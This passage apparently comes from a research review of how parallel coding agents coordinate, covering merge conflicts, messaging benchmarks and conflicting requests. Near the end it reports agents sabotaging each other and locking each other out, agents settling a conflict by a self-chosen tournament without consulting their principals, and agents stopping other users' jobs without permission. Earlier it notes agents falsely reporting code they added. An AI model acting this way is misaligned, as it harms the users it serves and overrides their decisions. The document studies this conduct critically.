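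Xia and colleagues must have counted such failures in the constructed tier, because the agent's new function doesn't exist in the version with only the scripted change. If they applied the written rule strictly to the mined pairs, their count of one case in 834 mainly covers damage to behaviour that existed before either patch, and could have left out conflicts that broke one of the new features. A better rule would exclude a test only if the other patch alone breaks something that worked in the starting version.

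### Rare, or already removed by review?

Taken at face value, one case in 834 means that agents doing two real tasks in related code hardly ever break each other's work. GPT-5.5 also showed no interference in 72 runs on the most closely connected of the mined pairs. If these results are typical, semantic conflicts are a minor problem, and the constructed tasks show only that they can be provoked.

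Xia and colleagues suggest instead that development and review had already removed most conflicts from Django's history. If a change would break a colleague's work, a reviewer may ask for a revision, and a pull request that nobody can reconcile with the rest of the code never merges. The two pull requests behind the `phone2numeric` task fit this explanation. One changed the arguments of a function that the other called, but existing calls still worked. To create a conflict, the researchers had to replace that change with one that broke existing calls.

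Review can explain only part of the result, though. Agents wrote the patches in the 834 runs from scratch, so nobody had reviewed them. Review could have affected which pairs of tasks were in the history and what their tests required, but it couldn't have repaired the agents' code. So the mined tier is still some evidence that agents usually write compatible patches when the tasks are compatible, although the doubt about the count remains.

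The data from Uber fit neither explanation in its simplest form. Reviewers had approved every change before it entered the queue, yet two changes to the same part of the code had a 5% chance of a real conflict. Reviewing changes one at a time evidently doesn't remove all conflicts. A 5% chance also isn't negligible when many agents work on the same part of a program. Eight patches form 28 pairs, so at that rate one would expect 1.4 conflicts. Uber's figure may be higher than Django's partly because Uber recorded conflicts as they arose, while Django's history mostly contains what was left after people had dealt with them. Uber's changes came mainly from people, so the rate for agents may differ.

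One early experiment, *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025), examined agents' combined work before any human repaired it. Up to five agents edited the same document simultaneously, much as people do in an online word processor. The document used a *conflict-free replicated data type*, a data structure that puts simultaneous edits in a fixed order so that every copy ends up identical. This made textual conflicts impossible. One agent wrote an outline with placeholders, and the others, who could see each other's edits, claimed placeholders and filled them in.

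Pugachev ran this 600 times on six small web programs, half the time with agents working in parallel. No merge failed, but after inspecting 60 runs by hand he estimated that 5% to 10% had semantic conflicts, such as two declarations of the same name or values of incompatible types. This estimate isn't reliable, because the same passage gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which can't average to 5–10%. In five of the six tasks, the parallel agents also produced fewer type errors per 1,000 characters than agents working in sequence, so some of the faults may have been ordinary mistakes. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old. The experiment shows that semantic conflicts can remain when textual ones are impossible, but not how common they are.

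Which explanation is right matters a lot for unsupervised agents, because if review keeps conflicts rare, they will become more common when nobody reads the patches. If conflicts are rare anyway, skipping review will add few of them.

To learn whether conflicts are rare or are removed by review, Xia and colleagues call for records of parallel agents' work from before anyone reviews or repairs it, including the shared starting version, the separate patches and the intermediate states. Researchers could then draw pairs of patches at random, test the starting version, each patch and the merged code, and repeat the tests after review. A low failure rate both times would mean that conflicts are rare, while a high rate that falls after review would mean that review removes them.

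No existing dataset allows this comparison. Subramanian and colleagues would still have to build and test the merged code for their pairs of pull requests. For *BulkPR-Bench*, Xiong, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 581 new pull requests for 18 real repositories, with deliberate conflicts and dependencies among them, because project histories can't show how untried combinations would have behaved. Six models that could read the patches found only 35% to 58% of the critical conflicts and dependencies. Because the researchers chose the conflicts, the benchmark can't show how often they arise naturally.

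Zhang comes closer by running hidden tests on successive versions of programs that a main agent and its subagents wrote together. In 7 of the 70 runs in which subagents wrote code, the main agent alone made a total of 12 edits to a subagent's module, and after each one, at least five hidden tests that had been passing failed. The main agent was editing the subagent's code directly, so these weren't merge conflicts, but researchers could use the same method on separate branches to measure the missing rate.

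## Messages between agents: what they cost and what they prevent

An agent that doesn't know about another agent's change could ask what changed. Accurate messages prevented most failures in Xia and colleagues' constructed tasks, but the researchers supplied those messages. Agents that work at the same time have to decide for themselves what to tell each other and when.

### What research on programmers predicts

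In *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development*, Herbsleb and Mockus (2003) examined two years of changes in two departments of the telecoms company Lucent. In one department, a change took about 5 days when everyone involved worked at the same site and 12.7 days when they worked at different sites. In the other, the figures were 7 and 18 days.

Changes split between sites involved more people, and changes with more people took longer. Distance itself doesn't seem to have caused the delay, since split changes weren't significantly slower than single-site changes that matched them in size, number of people and how widely they were spread across the code. Waiting for answers probably contributed too. In a survey, employees reported about two delays a month because they needed information or a decision from a colleague, whether that colleague was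 local or remote. The local delays averaged 0.9 days and the remote ones 2.4.

Too little communication also causes trouble. Herbsleb and Grinter found that integration was the hardest part of a project split between sites, largely because informal communication had broken down.

Cataldo and Herbsleb (2013), in *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures*, measured whether the right people coordinate. Let *T*(*i*, *k*) be 1 if programmer *i* edits file *k* and 0 otherwise, and let *D*(*k*, *l*) be the number of earlier tasks in which files *k* and *l* changed together. The need for programmers *i* and *j* to coordinate is then

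need(*i*, *j*) = Σ_*k* Σ_*l* *T*(*i*, *k*) · *D*(*k*, *l*) · *T*(*j*, *l*)

*Congruence* is the share of agent pairs with a coordination need above zero that did coordinate. Suppose Agent A edits `prices.py`, B edits `invoice.py` and C edits `help.py`. The price and invoice files have changed together six times, the invoice and help files twice, and the price and help files never. A and B therefore need to coordinate, and so do B and C. If A exchanges messages with both B and C, but B and C exchange none with each other, congruence is 1/2. The messages between A and C take time but don't raise the score.

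Cataldo and Herbsleb calculated congruence for a data-storage project with 114 developers and a car-software project with 380. When they counted members of the same team as coordinating, the estimated probability of a defect in a file was 18.6% lower at the highest observed congruence than at the lowest in the first project, and 7.6% lower in the second. Higher congruence was also associated with fewer defects when they measured coordination from chat logs and task comments, which they had only for the first project. Earlier, Cataldo, Wagstrom and Herbsleb had found that tasks took less time when congruence was higher, and Cataldo, Herbsleb and Carley had found the same for resolving change requests.

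This research suggests two predictions for coding agents. Messages should take up steps that an agent could otherwise use to work on its code, and they should help only if they concern the actual dependencies between the patches. The second prediction goes somewhat beyond the human data, which recorded whether two people discussed a task but not whether they discussed the right detail of it.

### CooperBench: two features, two agents

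*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) tests how well agents coordinate by message. It has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. The researchers wrote a pool of small features for each of 34 starting versions of the code, and each task combines two features from one pool. A feature changes about 52 lines on average. The researchers also wrote tests for each feature and a combined solution for each pool, to confirm that its features are compatible. But in 77.3% of the tasks, the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict, so agents that ignore each other are likely to write conflicting code.

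Each agent gets one feature and up to 100 actions, and works in its own container, where it can't see the other agent's files. It can send free-form messages, which the other agent receives at its next step. Afterwards, the evaluation tries up to three ways of combining the patches: an ordinary Git merge, a *union merge* that keeps both sides of every conflict, and a small language model trained to clean up trivial conflicts. The pair succeeds if the combined code passes the tests for both features.

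Khatua and colleagues put the joint success of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 25%, about half the single-agent baseline. The counts in their appendix give slightly higher figures:

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Coordination gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 20 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 21 points |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 22 points |
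| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 8 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 2 points |

The two Qwen models have small gaps mainly because they could do so few of the tasks alone. Khatua and colleagues rated each task's difficulty by the share of models that failed it alone, and found the largest gap on tasks of middling difficulty. The gap has to be small on the hardest tasks, since a single agent hardly ever succeeds either. The researchers suggest it is small on the easiest tasks because agents have effort to spare for coordinating. Success fell further with three and four agents.

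### Fewer conflicts, but no more successes

Messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps, divided about equally between plans, questions and progress updates. To find out what effect the messages had, Khatua and colleagues ran the same tasks without the message tool. The table gives the percentage of pairs that succeeded with an ordinary merge alone and with all three methods of merging.

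| Model | Ordinary merge, no messages | Ordinary merge, messages | All methods, no messages | All methods, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 20.4 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.3 | 16.7 | 27.3 | 25.9 |
| Average of all five models | 8.6 | 10.7 | 17.6 | 17.1 |

With an ordinary merge, messages helped GPT-5 and Claude considerably. But the union merge, which simply keeps both versions, helped more even without messages, and once the evaluation used all three methods, messages made no significant difference for any model. Messages apparently prevented mostly conflicts that keeping both versions could resolve anyway. The same messages would be more useful in a project where any textual conflict stops the merge.

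A plan at the start was the best predictor of a clean merge. Pairs of agents that sent one in their first message had conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for the rest. Pairs without conflicts also mentioned more line numbers (32.6 on average, against 22.5) and sent more plans per question. Khatua and colleagues found the benefit of an early plan in seven of eight difficulty groups, so it isn't just a result of agents planning early on easy tasks. However, they measured difficulty for a single agent, and features that are easy to keep separate may be both easier to plan for and less likely to conflict, so the early plan may not explain the whole difference.

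Agents can agree on where to edit without agreeing on what to build. In one task, two agents extended a function in the Jinja template library that groups items, such as users by city. Agent 1 had to add an option called `case_sensitive`, switched off by default, and Agent 2 an option to reverse the order of the groups. They exchanged ten messages totaling over 3,000 words, mostly about who would edit which part of lines 1161 to 1230. To avoid a conflict, Agent 2 put both options in its patch, but it reported that `case_sensitive` was switched on by default. Neither agent corrected this, and the task failed.

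In Khatua and colleagues' account, Agent 1 gave the right default value, but Agent 2 never confirmed it and Agent 1 didn't react to the wrong one. They say the agents never discussed the default, but the right value was in the conversation, so a check would have been enough. This pair would have perfect congruence by Cataldo and Herbsleb's measure, which shows that the two agents who needed to coordinate did talk but not that they settled the wrong question.

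Many messages were also faulty in themselves. Khatua and colleagues had a language model search the conversations for three kinds of fault, and it had to quote its evidence:

- *Repetition*: an agent reported twice, in slightly different words, that it had added the same code at the same lines.
- *Unanswered questions*: one agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got a reply, so each continued on its own assumptions.
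- *False statements*: an agent announced that it had added two arguments to a function, but the merged code had only one of them, and a call that used the other failed.

Repetition mostly wastes steps. A false statement is worse than silence, because the other agent may build on it.

### Do agents lack social intelligence?

The researchers attribute these failures to agents' lack of *social intelligence*, the ability to understand others, communicate effectively and coordinate actions. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), senior author Diyi Yang calls this, rather than coding skill, "the key bottleneck for AI collaboration." Her co-author Hao Zhu adds that models learn in training not to use language socially. In the article's example, one agent warned its partner not to add a certain piece of code because it would cause a merge conflict. The partner replied that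 it would add the whole section, including that piece. The merged program kept the partner's version, which was wrong, and the first agent's tests failed.

Missing information can't explain that case, since the partner had read the warning. But CooperBench has no human comparison. Two programmers who could send each other text but never see each other's code might also do badly, as Herbsleb and Grinter's study of a split project suggests. The low scores have at least three other possible explanations.

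One possible reason agents discussed where to edit but neglected what to build is the prompt. It included instructions to prevent merge conflicts, give exact file paths and line numbers, and divide each file into separate ranges of lines, but none to agree on names, default values or behaviour. It also required a final status message, which may account for some of the repetition. Khatua and colleagues report that improving the prompt helped only marginally, but the improvements they describe were about conflicts over lines and when to send updates.

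An orchestrator can make the same omission even when its subagents don't message each other. In an example from *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), the coding tool Kimi Code had subagents rebuild a Python library. Kimi Code gave the coding and testing agents separate files, but no complete description of the interface they shared.

Isolation is another possible explanation. An agent in CooperBench can't open its partner's files to check a claim. Khatua and colleagues suspect this causes trouble, because training teaches models to distrust what they can't verify.

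The CooperBench project (2026) ran nearly the whole benchmark with GPT-5.5 in May 2026. Two agents that could fetch each other's code through a shared Git repository succeeded on 51% of the pairs, and a single agent succeeded on 56%, a gap of less than 5 points before rounding. In the original study, the gap was 20 points with GPT-5, but the harness and merge rule also differed.

Only 13% of the pairs produced two patches that merged cleanly. In 32%, both agents submitted identical patches, and in 56% the patches conflicted and the evaluation used only the first agent's patch. So even if every clean merge passed, at least 38% of all pairs must have succeeded because one agent's patch contained both features. Shared Git seems to have worked largely by letting one agent do the integration. The same report warns that some pairs synchronised so eagerly that they lost one of the two features.

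The 2025 models may have been too weak. Working alone, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 56% of the task pairs, compared with 48% for GPT-5, and it may also be better at coordinating. We can't tell from the May 2026 run how much of the smaller gap is due to the model, because the run didn't include pairs of agents that could only send messages.

Some evidence also counts against a general lack of social ability. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) tested agents in games that require cooperation with an unfamiliar partner. The most capable agents did better than earlier methods in the cooking game Overcooked and the card game Yokai, but had mixed results in Hanabi. Weaker models did worse. Games have fixed rules and don't require players to agree on an interface, so this doesn't prove that the same agents would coordinate well on code. Results from *CoCoBench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated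 physical tasks, fit the isolation explanation better. Messages generally helped separate agents, but only partly made up for the loss of a shared view of the situation.

Isolation probably explains part of the gap, since the gap was much smaller when agents could see each other's code. To find out how much, researchers would have to run the same model on the same pairs with and without that access. Social intelligence may still matter, because access to more files won't stop an agent from ignoring a clear warning.

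### Methods that narrowed the gap

The May 2026 rerun also tested a team with a lead agent. The lead and the other agent each implemented a feature and shared a task list and a scratchpad for notes. The lead then integrated both patches and ran the tests again. This team succeeded on 61% of the pairs, more than a single agent did. It succeeded on 62% without a set of coordination rules that had the lead remind its partner to mark tasks as done. The shared notes apparently helped much more than the reminders. In a test on about 50 pairs, successes fell from 31 of 50 to 15 of 46 without the scratchpad.

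But coordination took time, as expected from the human studies. The median task took 3 minutes 50 seconds for a single agent and 3 minutes 26 seconds for two agents with shared Git. Halving each agent's work saved only about 10% of the time, and the true saving is probably smaller because the single agent ran on a busier machine. The team with a lead took 4 minutes 23 seconds, because the lead worked for about two more minutes after its partner finished.

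Taking turns may work better when the features are closely connected. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) reports results for 14 pairs of such features. Agents that worked one after the other, with the first passing on a contract for the second to follow, completed 8 pairs. A single agent completed 5, and agents working simultaneously completed 2 or 3, depending on how they split the work. Fourteen pairs is a very small sample, but the result makes sense because the second agent receives a description of existing code, much like the messages in Xia and colleagues' experiment, rather than a promise about code not yet written.

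*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that tries to make agreements between agents binding. After repeated trouble, agents propose rules, for example that someone must review every change to an interface, and the harness applies the rules they adopt to later work. New agents working on a new program scored 25.4% for correct behaviour without such rules, 34.6% when they could read them, and 41.2% when the harness also applied them. Reading the rules helped, but some agents evidently read a rule and didn't follow it.

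On a subset of 47 CooperBench pairs, Relic succeeded on 28 and a single agent on 26, a difference that could easily be chance. Two agents in the benchmark's standard arrangement did worse than the single agent. Relic's headline result of 79.1% is for the full benchmark minus 183 of its 652 pairs, which Du and colleagues excluded as broken. If those pairs counted as failures, the rate would be 57%. If that many pairs really are broken, the original benchmark understated the success of both single agents and pairs of agents.

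In *AgentRoom*, Cho and Lee (2026) let two agents edit the same live files, announce their status and claim files before editing them. With models that ran reliably in this setup, pairs abandoned fewer tasks than single agents did, but the main experiment had only four tasks. Other responses to CooperBench rely less on conversation. In Shepherd, for example, a supervising agent watches the pair and intervenes (as cited in *Claim Plane*, 2026).

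### When the edit is the message

Agents that share files can learn about each other's work without a message, since an edit shows what somebody did and where. This works only if they notice the edit and interpret it correctly.

Tan, Meng and colleagues tested this in *SWE-Touch* (August 2026) with simulated users who change the code while an agent is working. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of real bug reports. For nearly every task, a separate agent wrote a small, plausible edit that conflicts with the fix. The edit doesn't solve the task, and the reference solution fails when applied on top of it. When the agent under test read or changed the relevant lines, the harness applied the edit and sent a message about it from the "user", up to three times per task.

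The edits lowered the success rate of nine models by 7.7 percentage points on average. GPT-5.5 lost only 1.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. For four models, Tan and colleagues also separated the effect of the message from that of the edit:

| Change in success rate (points) | GPT-5.5 | GLM 5.1 | MiniMax M2.7 | Qwen 3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message only | −2.0 | +2.5 | 0.0 | +3.0 |
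| Edit only | −1.0 | −4.0 | −9.5 | −2.5 |
| Edit and message | −2.0 | −1.5 | −12.0 | −3.0 |

Differences of two or three points on 200 tasks may be chance, but announcing the edit did not solve the problem. Conflicting edits lowered the average success rate of seven models by 7.2 points, while edits compatible with the task lowered it by only 0.1, so the interruption itself was not the cause.

Tan and colleagues then examined runs that failed on tasks the same model had solved without interference. In 63.3% of these, the conflicting code was still active at the end. Claude Opus 4.8 left it in place in only 17.2% of its failures, but in another 37.9% it replaced the code with something that was also wrong. Agents therefore need to notice a change, work out what the code should do now, and test that.

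These results may not carry over directly to edits by other agents. The message attributed the change to the user, and an agent may have good reason to defer to its user but not to another agent. The edits were also deliberately wrong for the task, whereas another agent's patch is usually right for its own task and may need to be combined with the first agent's work.

Still, the experiment suggests a limit to what shared files can achieve. GPT-5.5, which did so well with shared Git, was also the model that conflicting edits affected least, so weaker models might gain much less from seeing each other's code. Even the strongest models had trouble on longer tasks. On 25 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, conflicting edits lowered GPT-5.5's score by 8 points and Claude Opus 4.8's by 10.

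## When agents receive requests that pull against each other

How much two agents need to coordinate depends on what their principals have asked for. Mediratta and colleagues distinguish three relations between requests, to which we can add a fourth:

- *Independent*: each agent can write its patch without knowing about the other, and the merged code does both jobs.
- *Complementary*: the two patches have to share an interface, so the agents must choose the same names, arguments and return values.
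- *Contradictory*: the obvious patch for one request excludes the obvious patch for the other, but some other program would satisfy both.
- *Incompatible*: no program can satisfy both requests.

The table gives an example of each, based on the earlier five-line function that adds up prices and a shipping charge of 5.

| Relation | Agent A writes | Agent B writes | Code that satisfies both |
|---|---|---|---|
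| Independent | `goods = sum(prices) * 0.9` | `return round(due, 2)` | Both lines |
| Complementary | `def shipping_for(country): return (5, "EUR")` | `due = goods + shipping_for(country)` | A's function returns only `5` |
| Contradictory | `goods = sum(prices) * 0.9` | `goods = sum(p for p in prices if p > 0)` | `goods = sum(p for p in prices if p > 0) * 0.9` |
| Incompatible | `shipping = 0` | `shipping = 6` | None |

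In the complementary example, A's function returns an amount and a currency, but B's code treats the result as a plain number. The patches can merge cleanly, but the program stops with an error because Python can't add a number to a pair.

The name "contradictory" is slightly misleading, because a shop can give a discount and also ignore refunds. Only the two versions of the line conflict. The incompatible requests do contradict each other, since one principal wants free shipping and the other wants to charge 6. For goods priced at 40 and 60, A's test requires a total of 100 and B's requires 106, and no function can return both for the same order.

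Tests can also make compatible requests look incompatible. In the earlier example of the discount and handling fee, the correct total failed both agents' tests. Somebody has to read the requests as well as run the tests to find out whether one solution can satisfy them all.

### How ParallACT selects its pairs

ParallACT contains 85 contradictory and 70 complementary pairs of requests from 11 open-source projects. One request in each pair comes from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks from real projects, and the other is new. The researchers wrote 27 pairs by hand, and GPT-5.6 Sol generated the other 128 using those as examples. A model and then a person checked that each new request read like a separate job from the one it was paired with.

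Each contradictory pair also had to pass five checks:

1. The original code fails both requests' tests.
2. A reference patch for each request passes that request's own tests.
3. Applying both reference patches one after the other fails the combined tests.
4. Merging them with Git also fails the combined tests.
5. A separately written joint solution passes the combined tests.

The third and fourth checks exclude pairs that an automatic merge could solve, and the fifth excludes incompatible requests. For complementary pairs, a test of the finished connection had to fail with either reference patch alone and pass with both. Because these checks select pairs that need coordination, the results can't show how often such pairs arise in practice.

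One contradictory pair of requests involves a function that checks whether text is a valid variable name in Ansible, a tool for managing servers. Request A is to reject accented letters and Python's reserved words. Request B is to add an option that accepts names with dots, such as `foo.bar`. When two agents worked separately, A's agent rewrote the body of the function without the new option, and B's agent added the option to the old body. Each patch passed its own tests, but no automatic way of combining them passed both sets of tests. A short joint solution keeps B's option and applies A's rules to each dot-separated part of the name.

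### One agent with both requests, or two agents with one each

Mediratta and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. On all 155 pairs, they ran GLM 5.3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash Next, which are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download them. Each open-weight model ran in both the Claude Code and Codex harnesses, for a total of six configurations.

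Agents working in parallel could be unaware of each other, aware but unable to communicate, or able to exchange messages. Some could send messages at any time, while others had instructions to announce their plans and compare notes at set checkpoints. The messages went through a shared file or separate inboxes. In another condition, each agent also received its partner's request. The researchers counted parallel work as a success if any of ParallACT's three combination rules produced code that passed the tests.

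The table shows the percentage of pairs that succeeded and their cost relative to a single agent given both requests. Cost is the number of tokens, weighted roughly by price. The first cost figure is for contradictory pairs and the second is for complementary ones.

| Condition | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Opus 4.8, cost | Open-weight average, contradictory | Open-weight average, complementary |
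|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, both requests | 62 | 86 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 60 | 72 |
| Parallel, unaware | 16 | 57 | 1.17 / 1.14 | 19 | 53 |
| Parallel, aware | 26 | 60 | 1.14 / 1.21 | 19 | 58 |
| Free messages, shared file | 20 | 63 | 1.42 / 1.43 | 24 | 66 |
| Checkpoints, shared file | 22 | 71 | 1.63 / 1.43 | 27 | 64 |
| Checkpoints, inboxes | 32 | 77 | 2.23 / 1.39 | 28 | 64 |
| Messages, partner's request known | 56 | 83 | 2.74 / 1.31 | 48 | 71 |
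| In turn: A, then B | 54 | 77 | 1.18 / 1.12 | 60 | 71 |
| In turn: A, B, A, B | 50 | 80 | 1.88 / 1.49 | 52 | 70 |

With Opus 4.8, two agents unaware of each other succeeded less often than a single agent, by 46 percentage points on contradictory pairs of requests and 29 on complementary ones. Lack of skill wasn't the main cause of this coordination gap on contradictory pairs. The separate test results imply that both agents' patches passed their own tests in 62% of these pairs, the same as the single agent's success rate, but only 16% of the combined patches passed.

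This was even clearer when the agents could run the benchmark's tests while they worked. Two unaware agents each passed their own tests in 49 of the 50 contradictory pairs, but their combined code passed in only 19. A single agent with the tests for both requests succeeded in 49. Making each agent better at its own task would therefore leave much of the gap.

Telling agents only that another agent was working on a related requirement in the same repository did little. The improvement for Opus 4.8 could easily be chance, and the open-weight models didn't improve at all on contradictory pairs. The prompt didn't give agents much to act on, but it can be enough for some complementary pairs. In one, A had to identify a type of network switch and B had to choose software labels based on A's identification. When B's agent didn't know about A, it wrote the identification itself, and its edits conflicted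 with A's. When it knew another agent existed, the combined code passed, perhaps because B's agent didn't write the identification.

### Why agreements still ended in conflicts

Messages helped somewhat, especially on complementary pairs, but they used more tokens. On contradictory pairs, the best arrangement for Opus 4.8 raised the success rate from 16% to 32%. It cost 2.23 times as much as a single agent, which succeeded on 62%.

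The agents often read each other's messages too late. About a third of messages went unread, and the recipient read only 21% to 23% before making its first edit. Agents checked for messages mainly at the beginning and end of their work. Poor message content doesn't seem to have been the main problem, although it often was in CooperBench. Mediratta and colleagues had a language model label the conversations and checked a sample of its labels by hand. The agents discussed their shared code in 88% of the contradictory conversations and 76% of the complementary ones.

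In 61% of the contradictory runs where the agents reached a concrete agreement on a design, their patches still conflicted. Two agents can agree on exactly how a function should work and then both write it, and different variable names or a different order of lines are enough to cause a textual conflict. Agreeing on the interface may be enough for a complementary pair, but for a contradictory pair the agents also have to decide which of them will edit the shared code.

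Agents that knew each other's requests assigned the shared code to one agent in 85% of their conversations about contradictory requests, and conflicts fell from about two thirds of runs to less than a fifth. Runs with an assigned owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the others. In 15% of runs, one agent did both tasks and the other withdrew, which works for two requests but would defeat the purpose of having many agents.

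Knowing the partner's request may not have caused this improvement. The agents in this condition also learned from their prompt that their changes would be merged and that both requirements had to hold afterwards. The ordinary message prompts contained nothing about merging. The agents could also use a command that waited up to 90 seconds for a message, which may have made them less likely to read messages late. Researchers would have to test these three changes separately to find out which matters most.

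Repairing the conflict afterwards helped only a little. Unaware Opus 4.8 agents succeeded on 14% of contradictory pairs with Git alone and 16% with the language model that resolves conflicts. For the open-weight models, success rose from 9% to 19%. But the resolver was the small model that CooperBench used, with about half a billion parameters. Mediratta and colleagues didn't test a much stronger model that read both requests, which could probably repair more, since a single agent with both requests succeeds on most of these pairs.

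### Taking turns, and the effect of edit history

Two agents that weren't told each other's requests succeeded most often when they worked one after the other. The second agent received only its own request, but it started from the first agent's finished code, so there was nothing to merge. With Opus 4.8, this succeeded on 54% of contradictory and 77% of complementary pairs, using almost the same number of tokens as working in parallel. The remaining gap between its success rates and the single agent's could be due to chance. With the open-weight models, two agents working in turn did about as well as a single agent.

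When the agent with request B went first, though, the open-weight models' success on contradictory pairs fell from 60% to 46%. Giving both agents a second turn cost much more and didn't improve the results significantly.

The main danger of taking turns is that the second agent removes the first one's work. Mediratta and colleagues counted an *overwrite* when an agent deleted at least half of the lines its predecessor had just added. This happened in 23% of hand-offs on contradictory pairs and 5% of those on complementary pairs. When Opus 4.8 agents worked in turn, 26% of the runs with an overwrite succeeded, compared with 55% of those without one.

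The researchers gave some agents access to the edit history and suggested using Git's log to see what the other agent had done and why. Overwrites rose from 15% to 30% of hand-offs, though the researchers had expected them to fall. When agents had two turns each, the share of runs in which an agent restored lines that the other had deleted rose from 15% to 39%.

The transcripts suggest an explanation. An agent without the history sometimes treated its predecessor's code as part of the existing program and extended it. When an agent had the history, it could compare the other agent's edits with its own request, and it often concluded that the edits were a failed attempt at the same task. It could also restore an earlier version with one Git command.

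An overwrite isn't always harmful, because an agent can replace the lines and keep their behaviour. Success on contradictory pairs fell only from 54% to 50% for Opus 4.8, which could be chance, and from 60% to 53% for the open-weight models, which probably isn't. The second agent didn't receive the first agent's request in any of the turn-taking conditions. Passing that request on with the code might prevent the misunderstanding, since the second agent could see that the edits served a different purpose.

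Taking turns works for two agents but becomes slow with many. If each agent needs half an hour, two agents in turn take an hour. The last of 100 agents would wait 49.5 hours before starting, whereas 100 agents working in parallel would all finish in half an hour, plus the time to combine their work. If new requests arrive more often than every half hour, the queue never gets shorter.

Only agents whose requests affect the same code need to take turns, and the rest can work in parallel. Before the work starts, however, each agent knows only its own request, so it is hard to tell which requests overlap.

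*MPAC* (2026) proposes a protocol in which agents acting for different principals announce what they intend to change. In a demonstration, one agent planned to fix a security bug and another planned to remove duplicated code from the same files. Both agents, asked separately, said the security fix should go first. Each needed about 10 to 15 messages for the whole process. This is a single example with a fairly obvious answer, so it shows that the protocol can work but not how it would handle two equally urgent requests.

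### When no program can satisfy both requests

When two requests are incompatible, the second agent can do its job only by undoing the first agent's work, so taking turns doesn't help. Even perfect communication would only show the agents that they can't satisfy both requests. *Claim Plane* uses the term *authority conflict* for incompatible claims that two agents hold over the same code before either has changed it. The agents may be able to resolve such a conflict themselves if a joint solution exists. Otherwise, somebody with authority over both requests has to choose between them.

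Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents received conflicting instructions. Anthropic ran three copies of the same model in Claude Code, each on its own virtual machine. Each copy was told to rewrite the same Python backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) in a different language. The backend was on a fourth machine that all three could change. At first, none of the agents knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

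With every model, the agents soon assumed the others' changes were deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage each other, though nobody had asked them to compete. They interfered with each other's programs, disguised their own and sometimes locked other agents out of the machine.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups. An episode ended by *force* when one agent shut the others out, by *passivity* when all but one gave up, and by *truce* when all agreed on a resolution. The rest remained unsettled. Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or remained unsettled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the more capable Mythos models were settled within two hours, and 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

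In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 that ended in a truce, one agent had first locked the others out and later reversed this. Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't necessarily cooperate better and can take forceful action more quickly. In many of the successful episodes, though, the agents recognised that they had conflicting instructions, apologised in writing, removed their harmful code and asked a person to intervene.

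In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead held a tournament. They compared the application's performance in each language and agreed to adopt the winner. In one case, the agent responsible for the Rust version proposed a measurable test that it expected Rust to win, and in its reasoning it warned itself not to look as if it was choosing the test for that reason. The other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their own users' instructions.

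This is clearly better than sabotage, but it's a poor way to make the decision. The principals might have cared which language their staff knew or how easy the code would be to maintain, and the agents decided without asking them. If the agents had stopped at the first sign of a conflict and reported it, the choice would have stayed with people.

The experiment may exaggerate how often incompatible requests lead to sabotage in ordinary coding. The agents changed a live system directly and had enough control over it to shut each other out. If each had worked on its own branch, all three versions could have coexisted until somebody chose one. Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the experiment, but it doesn't report how common that behaviour is.

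### Separate agents competing for shared capacity

Requests can also conflict because there isn't enough time or computing power for all of them, even if the code changes fit together. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied this in *Worse Together* by comparing one agent per user with a single coordinator serving all users.

In the test closest to ordinary coding, four users each wanted a faulty pull request fixed and merged before a release deadline. The agents shared one or two servers for running tests, so they couldn't merge everything in time. The researchers gave each pull request a value and compared the total value merged with that of the best feasible plan. Separate agents that could communicate achieved 81% of the best value with Claude Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, while the coordinators achieved 92% and 93%.

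When the separate agents merged two pull requests, they merged the more valuable one first only 19% to 49% of the time, compared with 97% to 100% for the coordinator. Teams reached 97% when every agent received the release manager's priorities and a lead agent told them which request to drop. Opus 5 did about as well with the priorities alone. This suggests that the agents mainly needed a rule for deciding whose request should wait, which a single coordinator could work out from seeing all the requests.

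In another test, agents shared a limited budget for running jobs. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a coordinator achieved 64%. Some GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, but Opus 5 never did. Episodes with such interference usually had higher total scores than other episodes of the same scenario, so a high group score can hide that an agent overrode someone's request.

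Paliskara and colleagues found that agents also read messages too late outside coding. In a test with shared food orders and travel bookings, one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that completed the order had almost always been sent this request, but the message had reached its context before it acted in only 47% to 67% of cases. The researchers then blocked agents from completing an order while they had unread messages, and reran episodes that had failed. With Opus 5, 73% of these succeeded, compared with 46% when rerun without the block. A coding harness could apply the same check before an agent submits its patch, although the agent might then have to rewrite finished code.

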